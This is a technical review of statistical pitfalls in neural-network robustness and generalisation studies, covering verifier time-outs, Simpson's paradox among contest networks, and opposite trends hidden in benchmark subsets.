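| MNIST, 3 layers | Standard | 0.027 | 0.002 | 4.9 | 0 | Yes |
| | FGSM | 0.174 | 0.003 | 31.5 | 0 | No |
| | PGD | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35.1 | 0 | No |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Standard | 0.068 | 0.003 | 19.4 | 0 | Yes |
| | FGSM | 0.223 | 0.003 | 36.0 | 0 | No |
| | PGD | 0.290 | 0.003 | 31.2 | 0 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | Standard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 43.9 | 29.8 | No |
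| | FGSM | 0.036 | 0.017 | 31.4 | 51.4 | Yes |
| | PGD | 0.006 | 0.023 | 29.8 | 61.7 | No |
| GTSRB, 6 layers | Standard | 0.008 | 0.005 | 25.0 | 0 | No |
| | FGSM | 0.023 | 0.019 | 66.2 | 0 | Yes |
| | PGD | 0.027 | 0.005 | 66.7 | 0 | Yes |
| GTSRB, 7 layers | Standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 62.9 | 0 | No |
| | FGSM | 0.014 | 0.028 | 75.8 | 0 | No |
| | PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 84.6 | 0 | No |

Adversarial training raised mean critical ε on every network, though the CIFAR-10 means cover only the solved images. Attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set support the same conclusion. PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 1.6% for the standard network and about 26% for both adversarially trained versions. On GTSRB, the seven-layer network had 15.5% accuracy with standard training, 31.3% with FGSM training and 38.5% with PGD training.

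The shape of the distributions was much less consistent. A variable is log-normal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Bosman and colleagues tested for this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. Critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 standard MNIST networks. After adversarial training, the values for both MNIST networks failed the test on test images. The values for the six-layer GTSRB network failed with standard training but passed after adversarial training. Those for the seven-layer GTSRB network failed on test images with all three training methods.

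Passing the test is weak evidence that a distribution is log-normal, because small samples rarely fail it. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network passed with 17 solved test images. When Bosman and colleagues took another 400 images for five of the MNIST networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test becoming too conservative in large samples, but a conservative test rejects too rarely. It seems more likely that the larger samples revealed a real departure from the log-normal shape, perhaps caused by the grid.

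The convolutional networks add little to the comparison between datasets because Bosman and colleagues tested two designs per dataset and no design on more than one. One MNIST design, convMedG, had a mean critical ε of 0.127 with standard training, 0.133 after PGD training at 0.1 and 0.288 after PGD training at 0.3. The mean for the other, convSmall, rose only from 0.138 to 0.149 with DiffAI, which trains on bounds like those a verifier computes, and to 0.159 with PGD. Of these six networks, only the PGD-trained convSmall passed the log-normal test on test images. On GTSRB, the test was invalid for both designs because some recorded values were zero, which has no logarithm.

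### The networks left out

Bosman and colleagues dropped the fully connected CIFAR-10 network from further analysis because its accuracy on unaltered images was low (54% with standard training, 37% with FGSM and 51% with PGD) and many of its images were unsolved. The unsolved shares in the table correspond to 17 of 57 correctly classified test images with standard training, 18 of 35 with FGSM and 29 of 47 with PGD. Excluding interrupted searches as well leaves 15, 6 and 4 complete searches, respectively.

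The researchers could have kept drawing images until enough were solved, but this would have added images merely because they were easy to verify. The resulting distribution would have described the easy images rather than the dataset. They were right not to, since a larger sample selected that way would look more reliable without being any less biased.

The paper's counts of failed queries suggest that the images went unsolved for a technical reason. Steps of 1/255 from 0 to 0.4 give 103 values of ε. The network with standard training had 41 unsolved training and test images and 4,223 errors, which is exactly 41 × 103. The count for the FGSM-trained network also matches exactly, and the count for the PGD-trained network is off by one. The verifier therefore seems to have failed on these images at every ε, including zero, where it only has to check the label of the unaltered image. The paper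 counts time-outs separately, and there were only 93, 101 and 219 of them. The GTSRB network with the same seven-layer design had no errors. It isn't clear why errors were more common after adversarial training.

Bosman and colleagues say they also excluded the FGSM-trained version of one convolutional GTSRB design because α,β-CROWN produced errors. But their results table has a row for the FGSM version and none for the PGD version, so the text or the table may name the wrong version.

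The researchers then excluded all the convolutional CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks from the rest of the analysis, because 19 to 60% of the CIFAR-10 images were unsolved and the recorded values on GTSRB were generally zero. Between 85 and 100% of the GTSRB searches were interrupted. All the failures on those networks were errors rather than time-outs, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

These exclusions still favor easy datasets, although they avoid selecting easy images. They leave only MNIST in the convolutional analysis. They also remove the seven-layer network from the fully connected analysis. That network was the only fully connected design used on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and it had the same verifier, grid and training limits on both.

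### Time-outs as missing data

If results are missing for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a random machine crash, the estimates only become less precise. Time-outs, however, are related to robustness, because how long a query takes depends on how close ε is to the image's critical value. A proof is usually quick when ε is well below that value, and an attack quickly finds a misclassified version when ε is well above it. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used a similar search with a one-hour limit and found many time-outs, particularly where the answers change from safe to unsafe.

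Robust images also tend to take longer to verify than non-robust ones, because a proof has to cover every allowed change, while one successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) gives image-by-image results for a CIFAR-10 network. A standard solver took 0.11 seconds to show that one image was not robust, but it ran for an hour without an answer on the first two images, which another method proved robust.

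Time-outs can reverse an architecture effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shallow network is robust on 40 of 100 images and a deep one on 60. The verifier settles every non-robust image, but proves robustness for only 36 of the shallow network's 40 robust images and 20 of the deep network's 60. If the analyst drops the time-outs, the shallow network scores 36/96, or 37.5%, and the deep one 20/60, or 33.3%. Counting time-outs as failures gives 36% and 20%, which is a larger error.

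In the study by Bosman and colleagues, adversarial training generally made verification harder. Time-outs on the three-layer MNIST network rose from 3 with standard training to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD. When a search was interrupted, they recorded the last proved ε instead of dropping the query, which understates robustness most where the unresolved gap is largest. On convMedG, PGD training at 0.1 raised the recorded mean by only 5%, from 0.127 to 0.133, but accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 0.2 rose from 10.8% to 40.6%. The average gap also grew, from 0.016 to 0.053, so unfinished queries probably hid much of the improvement. Bosman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small gains on their convolutional networks.

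Greater robustness does not always slow verification. DiffAI training cut the total running time for convSmall from 537 to 160 hours and halved the average gap. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) also found that networks trained against larger perturbations were faster to verify, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore have to check the direction of the bias for each training method.

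The choice of test cases can also leave out results before any query runs. *FocusBranch* (2026), which limits the number of changed pixels, settled 99.8% of cases at three pixels and 86.6% at five. It tested its CIFAR-10 network only at three because the bounds were too loose. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the OVAL21 benchmark, whose designers chose a separate ε for each image and network so that every case would be hard. The share of cases proved safe on such a benchmark reflects the verifier more than the networks.

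Missing images can also change the mix of classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences in robustness between digit classes for most MNIST classifiers they tested. If a verifier fails more often on some classes, the solved images no longer represent the dataset.

### Bounds for unsolved images

Researchers can report how much the missing results could matter without guessing what they are. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) plots, at each ε, the share of images proved robust, the share successfully attacked, and the share whose status is unknown. In the invented example, the shallow network has 36% proved and 4% unknown, so its robust accuracy is between 36% and 40%. The deep network's is between 20% and 60%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one.

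If a share u of the correctly classified images is unsolved and a share r of the solved ones is robust, then

(1 − u) × r ≤ robust share of all correctly classified images ≤ (1 − u) × r + u

The range is as wide as u. For the CIFAR-10 network, it is 30 points wide with standard training and 62 with PGD training, so the range for the difference between them is more than 90 points wide. Attacks can narrow these ranges with little computation. At 8/255, the PGD attack shows that the standard network's robust accuracy is at most 1.6%, regardless of what the verifier left undecided. For the PGD-trained network, the attack gives a looser upper limit of 26.4%, and only more proofs or stronger attacks can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

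The recorded mean critical ε is the lower end of the range of possible values, and adding the average gap gives the upper end. Bosman and colleagues shade the area between the two in their charts. On GTSRB with standard training, the mean is between 0.008 and 0.013 for the six-layer network and between 0.007 and 0.017 for the seven-layer network. The seven-layer network's mean could be anywhere from 0.006 lower to 0.009 higher than the six-layer network's, so it is unknown which is higher.

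The same calculation supports a benefit from FGSM training on the six-layer GTSRB network, whose mean rises to between 0.023 and 0.042. On the seven-layer network, the range for the mean after FGSM training is 0.014 to 0.042, which slightly overlaps the range for standard training. A benefit is still likely, because the mean could fail to rise only if nearly every standard result were at the top of its range and nearly every FGSM result were at the bottom.

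The published gap for the PGD-trained six-layer network should not be used this way. Two-thirds of its searches were interrupted, and an interrupted search has a gap of at least two grid steps, or 0.0078. The average gap must therefore be at least 0.0065, but the table gives 0.005, the same figure as for standard training.

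## A documented reversal in a contest on predicting generalisation

The reversal in the nine-network example was invented, and the one in the verified networks came from only five averages. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found Simpson's paradoxes among about 150 real networks. They studied test accuracy on unaltered images rather than adversarial robustness, so their results are evidence about how pooling can affect an estimate, not about which networks are robust.

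### The contest networks

The networks come from a contest at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. Contestants had to propose a measure, computed from a trained network, that predicts how well the network classifies new images. The organisers supplied networks for two tasks, many of them trained with poorly chosen settings.

The first task has 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They resemble VGG, a standard design that stacks convolutional layers and ends with dense (fully connected) layers. The second task has 54 networks of stacked dense layers, trained on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house-number digits.

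Martin and Mahoney analysed the networks in groups, six for CIFAR-10 and four for SVHN. The networks in a group all have the same depth but differ in batch size (the number of images used for each weight update), dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Some of the CIFAR-10 networks also differ in width.

### Scale and shape

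Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches its input in different directions. The first metric, LogSpectralNorm, measures the scale of the matrices by the largest eigenvalue in each of the L layers:

LogSpectralNorm = (1/L) × Σ log₁₀(largest eigenvalue of layer l), with the sum running from layer 1 to layer L

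The second metric, Alpha, measures the shape of the whole set of eigenvalues, which is called the spectrum. Most eigenvalues are small and a few are large. For each layer, Martin and Mahoney fitted a power law to the upper part of the spectrum,

density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

and then averaged α over the layers. If α is 2, eigenvalues become four times rarer each time λ doubles, and if α is 4, they become sixteen times rarer. A small Alpha therefore means that large eigenvalues are relatively common.

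Doubling every weight makes every eigenvalue four times as large, which raises LogSpectralNorm by 0.60 but leaves Alpha unchanged.

Statistical learning theory gives upper limits on test error that grow with the size of the weights, which suggests that a smaller LogSpectralNorm should go with higher test accuracy. In Martin and Mahoney's own theory, training builds correlations into the weights and makes large eigenvalues more common, so a smaller Alpha should go with higher test accuracy.

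### Opposite trends within groups and overall

The next table relates each metric to test accuracy within each group. R² is for a straight-line fit. Kendall's τ is the share of all network pairs in the group that the metric and test accuracy rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Depth | LogSpectralNorm, R² | LogSpectralNorm, τ | Alpha, R² | Alpha, τ |
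| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 | −0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | −0.51 |
| SVHN | 7 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
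| SVHN | 13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −0.74 |

In every group, test accuracy rises with LogSpectralNorm and falls as Alpha rises. Both trends keep their direction when the six CIFAR-10 groups are combined, but reverse when the four SVHN groups are combined. Martin and Mahoney show the combined trends in charts but don't give coefficients for them.

Separating the datasets doesn't remove this reversal, because all the networks involved were trained on SVHN. A dataset indicator would have the same value for all of them. The analyst needs a separate baseline for each depth.

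The reversal is more convincing for Alpha than for LogSpectralNorm. In the 13-layer group, LogSpectralNorm has a τ of 0.01, so there is hardly a trend to reverse. Alpha has a clear negative trend in all four SVHN groups, though the listed settings for one of the 10-layer groups (one batch size, three dropout rates and two weight decays) allow only six networks.

It is less clear what Alpha measures in these networks. Many of the spectra don't follow a power law closely, and the fitted α depends on where the fit starts. On SVHN, the distance between the spectrum and the fitted power law predicted test accuracy within groups better than Alpha did, with an average R² of 0.71 compared with 0.58. The reversal still holds, but these results make the theory behind Alpha a less certain explanation of the trend within groups.

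### Matching the training settings was not enough

The SVHN networks are close to a crossed design. Each of the three depths has 18 networks, which matches the 18 possible combinations of three batch sizes, three dropout rates and two weight decays. The average batch size, for example, is about the same at every depth, so a regression of test accuracy on batch size would be protected against the reversal.

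Alpha is measured after training rather than set in advance, so its average can differ between depths even when the training settings match. The average must differ between the groups here, because equal averages would have kept the pooled slope negative.

A rank correlation gives even more weight to differences between depths. The 54 SVHN networks form 1,431 pairs, 972 of which compare networks of different depths. Even if τ were −0.6 within each depth, a τ above 0.28 among the pairs of different depths would make the combined τ positive.

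This matters for robustness studies that test every architecture on every dataset, because that design protects a slope for depth but not a slope for something measured on the trained networks, such as the size of their weights or their Lipschitz constant. LogSpectralNorm is closely related to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a simple layered network. With a LogSpectralNorm of 1, this product is about 3,200 for seven layers and 3.2 million for 13. The bound varies so much with depth that a study relating it to robustness across networks of different depths could easily measure little besides the effect of depth.

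Martin and Mahoney point out that the combined trend and the trends within groups can both be correct, depending on the question. Someone tuning dropout for a 10-layer network needs the trend among 10-layer networks, while someone choosing among finished networks of mixed depth might do better with the combined trend. Neither trend shows that changing Alpha would change test accuracy, and Martin and Mahoney don't claim that it would.

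They also found that the trend for another metric, AlphaHat, doesn't reverse on SVHN. AlphaHat multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, then averages over layers. Within the CIFAR-10 groups, however, its average R² is only 0.09, compared with 0.55 for Alpha. Its τ can also have opposite signs on the two datasets, as it is negative in all four SVHN groups but +0.70 in one of the five-layer CIFAR-10 groups.

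### Counting predictions in the wrong direction

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) used a method that avoids confounding by depth or dataset. The researchers trained networks with every combination of five depths, five widths, five learning rates, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times with different random seeds, then tested 24 measures that are supposed to predict generalisation error, the difference between a network's error on test images and on training images.

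They call each comparison an environment. It consists of two combinations that differ in only one factor, such as three blocks of layers instead of four, with the same width, learning rate, training set size and dataset. Both combinations use the same dataset unless it is the factor being changed, so a difference in dataset difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of depth.

Let G and G′ be the generalisation errors of the two networks, and C and C′ the values of the measure. A good measure rises when the error rises. The sign-error is

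sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the measure and the error change in the same direction, the product is 1 and the pair adds nothing. If they change in opposite directions, the pair counts as one mistake. The sign-error is therefore the share of pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction, and guessing gives 0.5. Ten networks on each side make 100 pairs, so 20 wrong predictions give a sign-error of 0.2. Without ties, this is Kendall's τ on another scale, since τ = 1 − 2 × sign-error.

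Dziugaite and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with a clear difference in error and dropped pairs that were too close to rank reliably. With 10,000 test images, their rule drops any pair whose errors differ by less than about two percentage points. This removed most comparisons of width, leaving 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only width changed.

An earlier study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), had averaged such scores over all settings. Dziugaite and colleagues object that an average can hide a failure. Suppose one measure is wrong for 10% of the pairs in each of ten environments, while another is always right in nine environments and always wrong in the tenth. Both have an average sign-error of 0.1. The first measure's mistakes could be noise, but the second gets the direction of an effect wrong every time in the tenth environment. If a theory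 is meant to explain generalisation in that environment, its successes elsewhere should not offset this failure. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore score a measure by its highest sign-error in any environment, which is 0.1 for the first measure and 1 for the second.

By this standard, all 24 measures failed completely. Each had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction.

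Combining the datasets concealed a difference in how well the measures predicted the effect of depth. With both datasets included, every measure had a worst sign-error of 1 when depth changed. On SVHN alone, some measures predicted the effect correctly in every environment, including the path norm, which combines the squared weights along every path through the network. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the smaller CIFAR-10 networks overfitted badly, which may be why the measures failed there.

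The worst case is the maximum of many estimates, each based on at most 20 training runs, so chance alone will push it upwards. It also can't rank the 24 measures, since all of them scored 1. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the 90th percentile and the average, and separate the results by the factor that changed. That breakdown is more useful than the maximum for finding out where a measure fails.

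### Test coverage and robustness

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and researchers have proposed similar coverage measures for neural networks. Neuron coverage, for instance, is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust.

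They trained 14 designs on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from four families: LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet, whose layers contain several parallel branches. They used LeNet only on MNIST. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the altered images from each attack. Including the originals, this gave 100 networks. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an image that would change its label.

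Dong and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that differences between the datasets wouldn't affect them. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score on both (τ between −0.16 and −0.29). Other correlations appeared on only one dataset. On MNIST, several measures of how the attacks performed, such as the network's confidence in its wrong answers, correlated with the improvement in the CLEVER score after retraining. On CIFAR-10, measures of how well retraining had preserved a network's accuracy correlated with robustness.

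These correlations are significant on one dataset but not the other, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a change of sign. After retraining there were 42 networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so τ has to be beyond about ±0.21 on MNIST and ±0.24 on CIFAR-10 to be significant. One of two nearly equal correlations can therefore be significant and the other not. Showing that a correlation depends on the dataset requires testing the difference between the two values.

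The architecture seemed to matter more than the dataset. Dong and colleagues report that correlations for the GoogLeNet networks often had the opposite sign to those for the LeNet and VGG networks, especially between the attack measures and the improvement in robustness. They suggest that this is because GoogLeNet adds neurons within a layer instead of adding layers. Chance could also explain the difference, because three GoogLeNet designs and three attacks gave only nine retrained GoogLeNet networks per dataset. With so few networks, a τ of 0.4 in either direction would not be unusual even if there were no real relation.

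If the difference is real, the study's main correlations have the same problem as the combined SVHN results. Each main correlation is calculated on a single dataset but pools all the architecture families, so opposite correlations in different families could cancel out.

### One set of coefficients for 756 networks

Pooling can also work well. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) fitted one regression across two architectures and two datasets and lost little predictive accuracy. They predicted the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy), so this study was not about robustness either.

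They predicted the gap from margins, which measure how far training images are from the boundary where the network would change its answer. If f₁ is the network's score for the correct class and f₂ the highest score for any other class, then

margin ≈ (f₁ − f₂) / ‖∇f₁ − ∇f₂‖

The denominator is how fast the difference between the scores can change, so the ratio estimates how far the image would have to move to make them equal. Jiang and colleagues calculated this distance for the pixels and for the outputs of three hidden layers, then divided each distance by the spread of the values in its layer. For each of the four layers, they summarised the margins of the correctly classified training images with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and lower and upper limits that exclude extreme values. They used the logarithms of these 20 numbers as predictors in a linear regression.

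The table gives adjusted R², which allows for the number of predictors, and R² on networks left out of the fit.

| Networks | Number | Adjusted R² | R² on networks left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Both architectures, CIFAR-10 | 432 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
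| ResNet-32, both datasets | 540 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| All networks | 756 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Pooling probably works here because margins carry information about the dataset. Jiang and colleagues compared two residual networks with the same design and training settings, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network had smaller margins and lower test accuracy (44%, compared with 61%). Small margins go with poor generalisation both within and between datasets, so the two slopes roughly agree and pooling changes little. A network's depth, by contrast, is unrelated to the difficulty of its dataset.

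### What a high overall fit leaves open

An adjusted R² of 0.93 means that one set of coefficients predicts most of the variation across all 756 networks. The predictions can still be poor within a group, because groups with a wide range of outcomes account for most of the variation. In an invented example, two equally large groups have the same average gap, but the gap's standard deviation is 20 points in the first and 2 points in the second. A regression with a typical error of 4 points in both groups has an R² of 1 − 16/202 = 0.92 overall and 1 − 16/400 = 0.96 in the first group. In the second group, R² is 1 − 16/4 = −3, which means the regression's predictions are far worse than using the group's average for every network.

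The ranges in the real data are just as uneven. The gap runs from 1 to 75 points for the CIFAR-100 networks but only from 6 to 13.5 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well the joint regression does in each group. It may do well in all of them, but the overall figure would look much the same if it did badly on the CIFAR-10 residual networks.

Dziugaite and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted one straight line per measure to all 1,000 of their combinations. The average errors were nearly the same for every measure, but the largest errors differed more.

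The joint fit is also a poor guide to individual coefficients. When Jiang and colleagues fitted the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 separately, 10 of the 20 coefficients had opposite signs on the two datasets. Only 6 had the same sign in all three separate fits. The predictions can still agree because the five summaries of a layer's margins tend to rise and fall together. In the first hidden layer, four of the five coefficients change sign between the datasets, and on CIFAR-100 they range from −14.3 to +9.95. But if all five summaries rise by the same proportion, only the sum of the coefficients matters, and it is positive on both datasets, at 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100. A regression can therefore predict the outcome well even when the sign of any one coefficient means very little. This seriously limits its use in architecture studies, where the coefficient for depth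 or width is usually the result of interest.

Testing on networks left out of the fit doesn't establish whether the coefficients would work on another dataset. Jiang and colleagues held out a tenth of the networks at a time, having trained every configuration two or three times. Most of the held-out networks therefore had a near copy among the networks used for fitting, with the same design, settings and dataset. A harder test would be to fit the regression on CIFAR-10 and predict the generalisation gaps on CIFAR-100, or on a dataset as different as MNIST.

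## Opposite trends hidden within a single benchmark

In the contest, trends on SVHN reversed when the analysis combined networks of different depths. Opposing trends can also appear when the test images are divided. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of test examples on which otherwise better models do worse. They found such groups in every benchmark they tried, although those models did better on each benchmark as a whole.

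### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on new images from the same source as its training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training images, such as X-rays from another hospital. OOD accuracy differs from robust accuracy, which is measured on images deliberately altered to fool the model.

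Models usually lose accuracy on shifted images, but those with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) took 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a later set of similar pictures. On the probit scale, a straight line relating the two accuracies had an R² of 0.997. This scale converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2), which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it.

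The linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy does not hold on every dataset. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue samples, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. *RobustBench* (2020) does report a similar relationship for adversarial robustness, with a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on shifted versions of it.

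### How OODSelect finds the subsets

An overall trend can hide an opposite trend in part of a benchmark. In an invented example, three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They score 60%, 72% and 84% on three-quarters of the shifted images, but 80%, 60% and 40% on the other quarter. Their overall OOD accuracies are 65%, 69% and 73%, so higher ID accuracy appears mildly beneficial.

Every model sees every image, as in a crossed design, so the overall slope is the average of the two group slopes, weighted by the number of images: 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × (−2) = +0.4. The problem here is therefore heterogeneity within a dataset, not Simpson's paradox. (The averaging is exact for plain accuracy and only approximate on the probit scale.)

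OODSelect, the search method of Salaudeen and colleagues, looks for the quarter of images in this example without knowing what they have in common. The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy. They then run every model on every shifted image and record a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. After choosing how many images to select, S, they give each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

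correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy + λ × (S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets its strength. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, which gives a subset of about S images. There are too many subsets to check all of them, so the search may miss the best one.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for this search and another 20% to choose its settings. They calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

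### Seven tests, seven negative correlations

They used six benchmarks, one of which had two different hospitals as the shifted data. In the chest X-ray benchmark, models trained on four collections decide whether an X-ray from a fifth shows any abnormality. In CivilComments, language models classify online comments as toxic or not. The other benchmarks test models on tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon), animals at a new camera location (Terra Incognita), photographs from another collection (VLCS), and sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons (PACS).

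In the table, r is the Pearson correlation on the probit scale. Salaudeen and colleagues count a trend as negative if r is −0.3 or lower. The last three columns describe the largest subset with a negative trend. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Benchmark | Models | Shifted examples | r on all examples | Lowest r on a subset (size) | Largest negative subset | r there | Rank correlation there |
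| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.99 (30,000) | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.98 (7,500) | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.99 (5,000) | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.91 (250) | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
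| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.91 (250) | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.91 (10) | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.48 (10) | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but not for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. Requiring both correlations to be −0.3 or lower shrinks the largest subset from 60,000 images to 15,000 for hospital 5 and from 250 to 20 for PACS.

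MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't support this across the whole range. On the 55,000 X-rays, an r of −0.46 means ID accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models, so the best model overall could easily be average there. The 6% figure refers to the PACS subset, where the rank correlation is positive. The claim is much closer to the truth for subsets of up to 40,000 X-rays, where r is −0.95 or lower at most of the larger sizes.

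### Could the search succeed by chance?

A search over so many subsets will find a negative correlation even in noise. If a separate coin toss decided how each of the 1,080 models used for the X-ray search classified each image, models with lower ID accuracy would, by chance, do better on about half the images. Selecting that half would give a correlation of roughly −0.98 among those 1,080 models. On the same images, the correlation would be close to zero among new models whose classifications were decided by new coin tosses.

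The correlations in the table come from models that weren't used in the search, so this kind of chance can't explain them. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, except for some very small ones. Salaudeen and colleagues also ran a separate search for each subset size, and the selected subsets overlapped more than random ones would.

The held-out models are not fully independent, because a ResNet-50 in the test group may have a near copy in the search group. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, keeping each architecture family in only one group. In the example they give, chest X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear. The chest X-rays already had the clearest negative trends. The weakening suggests that some of the opposing trend is specific to certain families.

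The OODSelect evaluation held out models but not images, so new models trained on the same data will probably show the same trend on these images. The result doesn't establish how common such images are at another hospital, and OODSelect has no rule for deciding whether a new image belongs to the subset.

### Hard images and wrong labels

The search may simply pick images that are difficult or mislabeled. To test this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that the most models got wrong. Correlations were mostly near zero on small subsets of these images. This is a weak control, because scores at the bottom of the scale can't show a trend.

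Larger subsets of hard images are more informative. With 7,500 X-rays, r was −0.44 for the hardest images and −0.98 for the selected ones, so difficulty explains only part of the trend. Difficulty may explain more of the trend for hospital 5, where the rank correlation with 2,500 images was −0.74 for the hardest images and +0.26 for the selected ones.

Wrong labels alone can produce a negative trend. In a two-class task, models that are right on 70%, 80% and 90% of correctly labelled images would score 30%, 20% and 10% on similar images with the labels swapped. But random label errors make the trend negative only if more than half the labels are wrong, and then any model that beats chance on the true labels scores below 50%. Every model scored above chance on the selected Camelyon images, so random label errors are an unlikely explanation there. In Terra Incognita, some models were near or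 below chance.

Another result is evidence against wrong labels as the explanation, although Salaudeen and colleagues don't make this argument. They tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without training them on the benchmarks. These models' ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images had positive correlations of at least 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS and 0.84 on Terra Incognita. If the labels were wrong, the vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should also have done worse on the selected images, unless they had already learned the wrong labels from public copies of the data. The correlations of 0.94 for X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon are less useful, because models that mostly guess one of two classes will get similar scores on any two sets with the same class balance.

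### What the selected images have in common

A subset is easier to believe in if people can describe it. The X-rays come with medical and demographic records, so Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected images with the full set. The share labelled as having no abnormality was almost the same (39% and 38%), which rules out a simple difference in class balance. A category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) was more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%). The subset also differed significantly from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices.

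They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A seven-point difference in prevalence is not enough to establish this. The direct test would be to calculate the correlation for all patients with pleural conditions, whether or not the search selected them.

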